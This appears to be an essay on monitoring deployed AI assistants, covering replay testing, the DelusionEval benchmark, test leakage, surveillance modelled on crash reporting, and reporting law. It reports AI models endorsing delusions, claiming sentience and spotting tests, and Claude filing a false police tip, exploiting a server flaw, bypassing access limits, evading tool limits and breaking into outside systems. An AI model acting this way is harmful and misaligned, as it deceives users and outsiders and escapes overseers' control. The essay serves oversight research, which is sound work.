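Because replays use real prompts, models find them much harder to recognise as tests than ordinary tests. GPT-5.2 labelled 5.1% of replayed conversations and 5.4% of real ones as tests. Williams and colleagues also searched the model's private reasoning for statements that it was being tested for alignment. They found such statements in 0.007% of replays and 0.018% of real conversations, compared with 1.2% and 26.8% in two groups of alignment tests.

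However, GPT-5.2 was replaying its own conversations in this experiment. Before a release, the new model has to continue a conversation that an older model began, and it might detect that the earlier replies differ from its own.

### Why a single reply is not enough

Deployment Simulation generates only one reply per prefix. It can't reuse the user's next real message, because the user wrote that message in response to a different reply. Williams and colleagues tried simulating several turns in early experiments but found no meaningful improvement in their estimates.

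That may be true on average over all traffic, where many conversations are short. For harms that develop over a long conversation, the older model's replies can make the forecast badly wrong in either direction. If the new model would have challenged a delusion at the start, the delusion would not have grown as it does in the later prefixes, and the replay would exaggerate the problem. If the new model is more likely to start a delusion, few of the older model's prefixes will show the consequences, and the replay will understate the problem.

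Suppose that a new model endorses a delusion in 1% of replies if it hasn't already done so in the conversation, and in 40% if it has. Suppose also that an earlier endorsement appears in only 5% of the older model's prefixes. The replay would give a failure rate of

0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 40% = 2.95%.

In real conversations of 50 replies, the new model would often have already endorsed a delusion. Its average failure rate would be about 9%, three times the forecast. These numbers are invented, but Mehta and colleagues found that chatbots that had endorsed a delusion tended to keep endorsing it.

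Researchers can hold whole conversations with a model instead, but then they or a simulated user have to write the user's side. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) tested GPT-4o and GPT-5 in 56 conversations of 20 turns each. Some conversations had nearly the same average level of a behaviour but differed greatly in how it developed, which averaging single replies would hide. The models also behaved very differently in the ChatGPT app than through the API, which researchers normally use for automated tests, so a replay through the API may not reproduce what users experienced.

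### DelusionEval

*DelusionEval* is the best example of a test built from one narrow group's logs. Moore and colleagues made it from the Stanford transcripts of people who experienced delusions. It measures 16 chatbot behaviours from their codebook, such as endorsing a delusion, claiming to be sentient and discouraging self-harm.

The researchers divided the transcripts into overlapping passages of up to 20 messages and looked for those with the most examples of each behaviour. They used an AI judge to help choose passages that made sense without the rest of the conversation. Eight researchers then checked by hand that each passage showed the behaviour and removed identifying details that software had missed. They kept up to 50 passages for each behaviour, for a total of 677 from 18 people. Some passages were used for more than one behaviour, so 589 were distinct.

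The model under test replies to each user message in a passage. Before the next message, the researchers replace its reply with the original chatbot's, so the tested model never continues from its own earlier replies. GPT-5.1 then judges whether each of the tested model's replies shows the behaviour.

#### What the test found

Moore and colleagues tested 16 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and the Qwen family. The table covers four of the behaviours and gives the percentage of replies that showed each one, for some of the models and for the original chatbots.

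| Model | Endorsed a delusion | Claimed sentience | Expressed romantic interest | Discouraged self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1.2 | 13.9 | 21.1 | 70.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12.3 | 27.3 | 31.1 | 47.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32.1 | 50.2 | 59.2 | 37.4 |
| GPT-4o | 36.7 | 45.4 | 50.0 | 30.0 |
| Grok 4.20 | 62.3 | 66.2 | 71.9 | 37.4 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 9.0 | 10.9 | 10.7 | 5.7 |
| Original replies | 85.4 | 81.1 | 90.8 | 28.0 |

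GPT-5.4 did much better than GPT-4o, but newer, larger models were not always better. GPT-4o did worse than the older GPT-4 Turbo on delusions, and Claude Opus 4.7 showed more affection and attachment than the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. More reasoning made little difference. In one case, Qwen's larger model reasoned that it shouldn't claim to be sentient "in a scientific sense" but could do so within a story. The user planned to travel the world promoting AI autonomy, and the model then replied that this was the mission it was born for.

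Qwen3.5-9B shows why a test should measure good behaviour as well as bad. It seldom endorsed delusions, but it hardly ever discouraged self-harm either.

Comparing any model's new replies with the original ones is misleading. The researchers chose passages because the original chatbot had shown a certain behaviour, so a second attempt will usually show less of it, just as coins chosen because they landed on heads will often land on tails when tossed again. GPT-4o wrote about 64% of the original replies, but when the researchers reran it, its rate for the four delusion-related behaviours combined was 50.3%, compared with 86.2% in the transcripts. A developer could easily mistake such a drop for a successful fix. The fair comparison for GPT-5.4, at 15.6%, is with the rerun of GPT-4o.

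Besides selection, part of the drop may have occurred because the original chatbots had different system instructions, or memories of earlier conversations, that the replay left out. Moore and colleagues therefore warn that the test may underestimate how often such behaviour occurs in some real products.

Longer conversations made GPT-5.4 behave worse. When the researchers added the 350 messages that came before each passage, the share of replies that failed to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. Even after controlling for how often the chatbot had already shown the same behaviour, each additional 100 messages raised delusion-related behaviour by about 4 percentage points and lowered discouragement of harm by about 4. The main test is limited to 20 messages, so it probably makes models look safer than they are in very long conversations.

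#### How to read the scores

Models can't, and shouldn't, get a perfect score on every behaviour. For example, when GPT-5.4 Nano congratulated someone on 30 days of sobriety, the judge counted the reply as affirmation, which is part of the sycophancy score. It may also be reasonable for a reply to leave out a warning against self-harm if the previous reply included it.

The judge, GPT-5.1, also makes mistakes. In earlier checks of the 16 behaviours, its agreement with the human majority was only 0.51 (kappa). It also comes from the same company as the model with some of the best scores, so a second judge from another developer would be a useful check.

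The passages represent just 18 people, though leaving out any one person did not change the direction of the main comparisons between models. Moore and colleagues say a good result does not show that a model is clinically safe.

### Building a test for one group

An analyst could combine the two methods to test the suspected failure over medication:

1. Collect one prefix each from 1,200 people who mention bipolar disorder and discuss their medication. Include enough long conversations to analyse separately, and weight the results by how common long conversations really are in the group.
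2. Don't choose prefixes because the original reply was bad, since that would create the same false improvement as in DelusionEval.
3. Add some prefixes in which the assistant should be supportive, such as those from people whose doctors are gradually reducing a dose. Otherwise, a model could pass by objecting to everything.
4. Divide the people at random into two halves. Use one half to write the judge's instructions and check its labels against those of clinicians. Then freeze the instructions and the version of the judge, and keep the other half for the test.
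5. Run the current model on the held-out half and compare its failure rate with that of the original replies. If the current model also wrote those, a large gap suggests that the replay is unrealistic.
6. Run the new model on the same prefixes and record the forecast before release.
7. After release, apply the same judge to a fresh sample of the group's real conversations. Have people check some of its labels again, because it may misread the new model's style.

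With 600 held-out prefixes, a drop in the failure rate from 5% to 2% would mean 12 failures instead of 30, which would usually be enough to show an improvement. A drop from 5% to 4% would mean 24 instead of 30, which could easily be chance. If a small group doesn't include 1,200 suitable people, the test can still detect a large deterioration but not a slight one.

### When the test leaks into training

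A test loses much of its value if the model has already trained on the answers. This could happen by accident with prefixes from deployment logs. OpenAI takes its prefixes from users who let it use their data to improve its models, so the same conversations could also end up in training. A developer should choose the test users before training begins and exclude all their conversations from the training data, because another conversation with the same person may contain much the same story.

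Once the test is published, models may also be trained on it. The release of DelusionEval contains 725 passages, and researchers must apply for access. Stanford University's *DelusionEval Data Use Agreement* (2026) forbids them to share the data and allows only non-commercial research. These restrictions protect the participants and make leaks less likely, but every approved researcher receives the full set of passages. If Stanford had withheld some of them, it could have checked whether a model did suspiciously well on the released ones.

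A developer can make a similar check with fresh prefixes from the same group. If a model fails on 1% of the old ones and 5% of the new ones, it has probably learned the test cases.

Even without a leak, developers may fix the cases they test without fixing the wider failure. On OpenAI's hard prompts for non-violent wrongdoing, such as help with fraud, the failure rate fell from 7.7% with GPT-5.2 to zero with GPT-5.4. In real use it fell only from 13.2 to 11.4 per 100,000 replies. The rate for extremism stayed at zero on the hard prompts but rose from 0.8 to 4.6 per 100,000 in real use. A model can therefore score perfectly on a test while the same kind of failure barely improves or gets worse in real use, though these figures don't show that OpenAI trained on its test.

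OpenAI introduced the hard prompts because its models were already doing so well on its earlier standard tests. According to its August 2026 report on GPT-5.6, OpenAI built the prompts around real cases that its existing models had not yet handled well. The prompts give developers something to improve, but OpenAI warns that error rates on them don't represent average traffic.

The developer should therefore also test a fix for the medication failure on conversations with the same underlying cause but different details. The user might have epilepsy instead of bipolar disorder, write in another language, or mention stopping the tablets only in passing after an hour of talking about something else. If the assistant now objects only when someone names lithium, other patients are still at risk.

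## Running surveillance continuously

A test of how an assistant handles medication advice protects people only while somebody keeps running it, because the developer may change the model or users may start asking for something new. Surveillance means repeating the search of conversation logs on a fixed schedule, with thresholds that trigger action, a named person who decides what to do, and a record of what that person did.

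*Large language models require a new form of oversight* (Kellogg, Ye and colleagues, 2025) recommends much the same for hospitals that use language models. AI judges would screen outputs often and cheaply, and people would review the flagged cases. Each hospital would also decide who is responsible for finding the cause of a problem, because detecting a fault doesn't fix it. The paper leaves hospitals to refine the schedule and thresholds with experience.

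### Choosing a threshold

Suppose that an AI judge normally finds four cases of a certain failure in a group's conversations each week. The number varies by chance, so the team needs to decide how many cases should prompt an investigation. If the cases are independent, two possible thresholds compare as follows:

| Threshold | False alarms if nothing has changed | Average wait if the failure becomes twice as common |
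|---|---|---|
| 8 cases in a week | One every 20 weeks | 1.8 weeks |
| 10 cases in a week | One every 123 weeks | 3.5 weeks |

The higher threshold reduces false alarms, but they still add up when the team tracks many types of failure at once. With 200 types that each occur about four times a week, even a threshold of 10 would produce one or two false alarms every week. The team should therefore choose thresholds that produce no more alarms than its staff can follow up.

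A person should read every case of the most serious failures the same day, so these failures need no threshold. For other failures, setting the threshold in advance makes it harder for a company to explain away a result that would delay a launch. A later reviewer can use the record to see which alarms the company ignored and why.

### How Microsoft collected crash reports

Software companies have run surveillance on this scale for decades. Microsoft began collecting crash reports automatically in 1999, and within ten years about a billion computers were running its system, Windows Error Reporting. Glerum, Kinshumann and colleagues (2009), in *Debugging in the (Very) Large*, explain how it worked:

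1. Windows detects that a program has crashed, or has not responded for five seconds, and asks the user for permission to report it.
2. The computer labels the error with details such as the program's name, its version and the place in the code where it failed. Reports with the same label go into one "bucket", which should ideally contain all the errors caused by one bug and no others.
3. For more than 90% of errors, Microsoft collects only the label. Otherwise it asks for a small extract of the computer's memory, and programmers can request more if they need it.
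4. Microsoft's servers use about 500 further rules to sort the reports into better buckets.
5. Programmers usually start with the largest bucket.

The system also set the permission request to "no" unless the user changed it and blanked out serial numbers, and company policy allowed staff to use the data only to fix and improve programs. By default, the servers tried to collect only three memory extracts per bucket every 30 days. An AI developer could similarly count failure labels first and let staff open conversations only when a label is new or becoming more common, but this would protect users less because the developer usually already has the full conversation on its servers.

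Windows Vista programmers fixed 5,000 bugs that the system found in test releases, after other tools had helped them fix more than 100,000. Its reports also exposed bugs in Windows NT and Office that were over five years old and too rare to reproduce in a lab.

Some of these discoveries depended on comparing groups of users. When Microsoft received a wave of crash reports from a reputable part of Windows, it found that 96% of the affected computers were running the same driver, which is software that controls a device. Far fewer than 96% of all computers had that driver. Microsoft contacted the company that made the driver, which found the bug in its own code.

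#### What ranking by frequency misses

Microsoft's *How many failure reports does a bug have to get* (2010) describes each report as basically a vote for fixing that failure, and votes favour large groups. In a test version of Excel, the most common errors made up a quarter of all reports but only 0.2% of the buckets, while the rarest made up another quarter and 88% of the buckets. A team that works through failures from most to least reported may never reach one that affects only a small group. That order is reasonable for crashes that mostly lose people some unsaved work, but bad for replies that could lead someone to stop taking lithium.

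Counting reports instead of people can also distort the ranking. During an outbreak of malicious software in 2007, one computer sent 27,000 error reports.

Glerum and colleagues assumed that any bucket with a single report was a sorting mistake, because in their experience real bugs always occurred more than once. That assumption is fair when the reports come from a billion computers. An AI team with 2,000 conversations from a small group can't make it, because a real failure may have produced only one case so far.

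Microsoft also kept memory extracts from the most serious crashes for six months and sorted them again whenever it improved its rules. AI developers should do the same with logs. When they define a new type of failure, they can search older conversations to find out when it began and which model introduced it. This is a reason to keep logs longer, which conflicts with the privacy reasons for deleting them.

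### Finding the conditions that lead to a failure

Windows Error Reporting collected little data about successful runs of a program. Cooperative bug isolation, a research project that Ben Liblit and colleagues developed in the early 2000s, also used data from them. According to Glerum and colleagues, it sampled a program's behaviour across all its runs, combined the samples statistically to find the cause of an error, and slowed the program by only a few percent.

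The researchers added many small checks to a program, such as whether a function had returned a negative number. Each run recorded a random sample of these checks, so one user's report revealed little about what that person was doing. In one experiment, the combined reports traced crashes in a calculator program to code that wrote past the end of a list. A later version of the method scored each condition with a simple subtraction:

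increase = failure rate when the condition was true − failure rate whenever the program checked it

Suppose a program checked a condition in 10,000 runs and crashed in 500 of them (5%). The condition was true in 400 runs, and 200 of those crashed (50%). That is 45 percentage points higher than the crash rate for all 10,000 runs, so the condition is a good place to start looking for the bug.

An AI developer could score conditions such as "the conversation has more than 100 messages" or "the assistant used memories from earlier chats". If most of the failures among people in crisis occur when the assistant uses memories, the developer has something specific to fix, and the fix may help other users too. The score only shows a correlation, so the developer would need to replay some of the conversations without the memories. Someone also has to decide which conversations count as failures, which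 Liblit's team could largely leave to the computer.

### Why a misaligned reply raises no alarm

A crash is easy to detect because the program stops working, and the operating system can record where it stopped. But when an assistant agrees that a user no longer needs lithium, the software is still working normally and returns fluent text on time. A person or an AI judge has to read the reply to see that anything is wrong.

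Microsoft's programmers caught some faults that didn't cause crashes by having a program check conditions that should always be true and send a report if one was false. AI developers can use similar checks to find replies that contradict the log. If an assistant claims to have searched the web, a simple program can check whether the log contains a search. It can also check whether a coding agent that reported passing all the tests ever ran them.

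These checks would work better on logs from software developers than on those from people in crisis. A coding agent's log records commands and files that its claims can be checked against, but when a reply flatters a deluded user, nothing in the log contradicts it.

### A false tip that took months to surface

Even actions that leave a clear trace can go unnoticed. On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website, indicating that it might have information about an unsolved murder. Anthropic had told it to make up example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The police did not know about the tip until Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later. They then found it in their records, marked as spam and never forwarded to an officer. *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia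 Police a False Homicide Tip* (Mitchell, 2026) cites a TechCrunch report that Anthropic itself took more than two months to discover the tip.

Two days after contacting the police, Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Besides sensitive forms, it describes Claude exploiting a software flaw to run commands on a server, bypassing a restriction to reach data that required a fee or access token, and using link-shortening services to evade limits on its web tool. Anthropic says the cases it has identified had minimal real-world impact.

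All of this happened in Anthropic's own runs of the model. Anthropic could read every transcript without asking permission, so neither consent nor privacy explains the delay. A similar failure in users' private conversations could easily take longer to find.

#### What Anthropic was looking for instead

Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed transcripts of more than 141,000 cybersecurity test runs that summer, after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had broken into Hugging Face during testing. Anthropic found three incidents in which Claude models had gained access to other organisations' systems.

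That search missed some transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that staff noticed the gap in August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR, and found a fourth incident from January. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts in two stages. The first flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%, that showed signs of internet access, such as web addresses. Claude reviewed those in the second. The search found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

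Like Microsoft's system, this search used a check that takes little compute to decide where to look more closely. But even if the search included the Philadelphia transcript, it might not have reported it, because Anthropic considers the false tip much less severe than the break-ins. Even a search of nearly half a billion transcripts can miss a failure that its questions don't cover.

Anthropic also built a real-time classifier. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, it blocks a model that tries to escape a test or unexpectedly gains internet access, then alerts a person. This classifier might not have stopped the model in the Philadelphia case either, because that model was apparently meant to use live web pages.

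#### What would have caught it sooner

A much simpler check could have found the tip within a day. Submitting a form usually sends a distinctive kind of request to a website, so a program could have listed every form the model submitted and the site that received it. Someone with the authority to stop the test and contact the website's owner would have needed to read that list each day. Most importantly, someone would have needed to ask before the test began what the model might do to people outside the company.

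Anthropic has since removed live web access from its internal evaluations, according to *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026). This should prevent a repeat in those tests, but customers' agents still need the web, so someone has to monitor what they do there.

For failures in ordinary conversation, the delay depends heavily on how many conversations the team reviews. Suppose a new model fails in 1% of a group's conversations, the judge catches half of these failures, and the team acts after three cases. If the team reviews 50 of the group's conversations a week, it will wait 12 weeks on average. Reviewing 200 a week cuts the wait to three weeks, and reviewing 2,000 to about two days.

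### What medical device rules add

Microsoft chose to collect crash reports, but makers of medical devices have a legal duty to report harm. In the United States, a manufacturer must tell the FDA within 30 days of learning that its device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. The same deadline applies to a malfunction that would be likely to cause or contribute to either if it happened again. The deadline is five working days if the manufacturer has to act urgently to prevent serious harm to the public. Hospitals have ten working days to report deaths to the FDA and the manufacturer, and serious injuries to the manufacturer.

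The FDA publishes these reports in a searchable database called MAUDE. The agency warns that the reports may be incomplete, inaccurate or unverified, and advises against using them to calculate how often a device fails. They therefore have the same weakness as voluntary drug reports, even though many of them are compulsory.

The system depends on somebody connecting the harm to the device. That is easy when a pump stops, but much harder when software overlooks a tumour that the doctor also misses. If the cancer is found a year later, nobody may think to check what the software reported. Doctors are also unlikely to report every small error they fix, as the scarcity of comments on AI scribes' drafts suggests. A database of AI device reports is useful for spotting possible problems, but a small number of reports is therefore weak evidence that a device is safe.

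The duty to report malfunctions that have not yet hurt anyone would be valuable if applied to AI assistants. A developer that found its model telling people to stop their medication would have to report it without waiting for proof that someone had followed the advice.

### What the law requires of AI companies

The EU's AI Act of 2024 has two sets of monitoring duties, one of which covers high-risk systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan. Providers of these systems must follow a written plan to collect and analyse data on how the system performs throughout its life. They must report a serious incident once they establish that the system caused it or probably did, and no later than 15 days after learning of it. The limit is 10 days for a death and two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Organisations that use the system must also monitor it and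 inform the provider of serious incidents.

The Act originally applied these duties from August 2026, but the EU moved to postpone them to December 2027 for most stand-alone systems and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

An ordinary chatbot is usually not a high-risk system. Since August 2025, however, developers of the most capable general-purpose models have had a separate duty to track serious incidents and report them to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. The Commission's powers to enforce this duty began a year later. Serious incidents include deaths and serious harm to someone's health, so a case in which a chatbot contributed to a user's psychiatric hospitalization might qualify. But the developer would have to learn about the hospitalization, which is seldom mentioned in conversation logs.

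California has gone further than most US states. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) recommended a system for reporting harm from AI after release, arguing that even perfectly designed safety policies can't prevent every bad outcome. The state passed two relevant laws later that year.

| California law | Who must report | What they report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
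| SB 53 | Developers of the most powerful models | Critical safety incidents, such as a loss of control that injures someone | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| SB 243 | Operators of companion chatbots | How often they referred users to crisis services, and their procedures for handling suicidal thoughts | Every year from July 2027 |

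New York's governor signed a law similar to SB 53 in December 2025, with a 72-hour deadline. SB 53 is aimed mainly at catastrophes, so it probably wouldn't cover a chatbot that endorses one person's delusions.

SB 243 comes closest to requiring data on a vulnerable group, but its main figure, the number of referrals for help, is hard to interpret. Suppose two chatbots each talk to 1,000 suicidal users, and one recognises and refers 900 of them while the other recognises and refers 100. The second chatbot's company would report far fewer referrals, and a reader could wrongly conclude that its users were in less danger. The state would learn more if companies also had people read a random sample of conversations and reported how many suicidal users the chatbot had missed.

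The incident deadlines start only when the company discovers the incident or establishes a link to its product, so a 15-day limit would not have shortened the months in which nobody at Anthropic knew about the false tip. Such a limit could even discourage a company from searching for incidents, since it doesn't have to report those it never finds. The EU's requirement to collect data actively is meant to prevent this, but it covers only high-risk systems.

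### Who should run it

The provider is the obvious choice to run the surveillance because it has the logs and can withdraw a faulty model within hours. But it also has the most to lose from bad news, and it decides what counts as a failure. Microsoft had less of a conflict of interest when it traced crashes to another company's driver. An AI provider that searches its logs properly will mostly find faults in its own product, and the results may later appear in a lawsuit.

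Unlike the provider, a customer such as a hospital can compare an AI summary with the patient's record and find out what happened to the patient afterwards. But one hospital may have too few cases to recognise a pattern, and Kellogg and colleagues point out that a vendor may update its model without the hospital knowing. They suggest that hospitals record their use of AI in a standard format and monitor it together, which they say would not require sharing patient data.

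They also recommend pooling results from different tasks within a hospital. In their invented example, three tools that summarise medical information each leave something out only occasionally. The combined results show that the omissions happen when the input is too long. Pooling works here because the omissions have the same cause in all three tools. If only one group of patients were affected, adding everyone else's results would hide the problem, so a hospital should analyse its data both pooled and by patient group.

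People who talk to a chatbot at home have no hospital to do this for them. A regulator could act on their behalf, and it can compel every company to answer the same questions. It could also warn other companies when one finds a new failure. Such warnings would help, since Anthropic began its review of cybersecurity tests only after OpenAI's disclosure. But if a regulator sees only incident reports, what it learns depends on how hard each company has looked for failures.

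Independent bodies have less reason than the developer to protect a product's reputation. Anthropic agreed to have METR investigate the break-ins and found the fourth incident while preparing transcripts for METR, so the prospect of outside scrutiny helped before the investigation was complete. However, the initial agreement runs for eight weeks, and Anthropic says both sides must agree to extend it. An outsider whose access depends on the company can't provide continuous surveillance.

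The best arrangement is probably for providers to run the daily searches and for an independent body, with a legal right of access, to check how well the searches work. A regulator could fund this body through a fee on all large providers, so that none of them could end its work by cancelling a contract. Each quarter, the body could secretly add 20 invented conversations, each containing a known failure, to a provider's logs and count how many the provider found, and how quickly. If the provider found only four, its reports of no incidents would give the regulator little reassurance.
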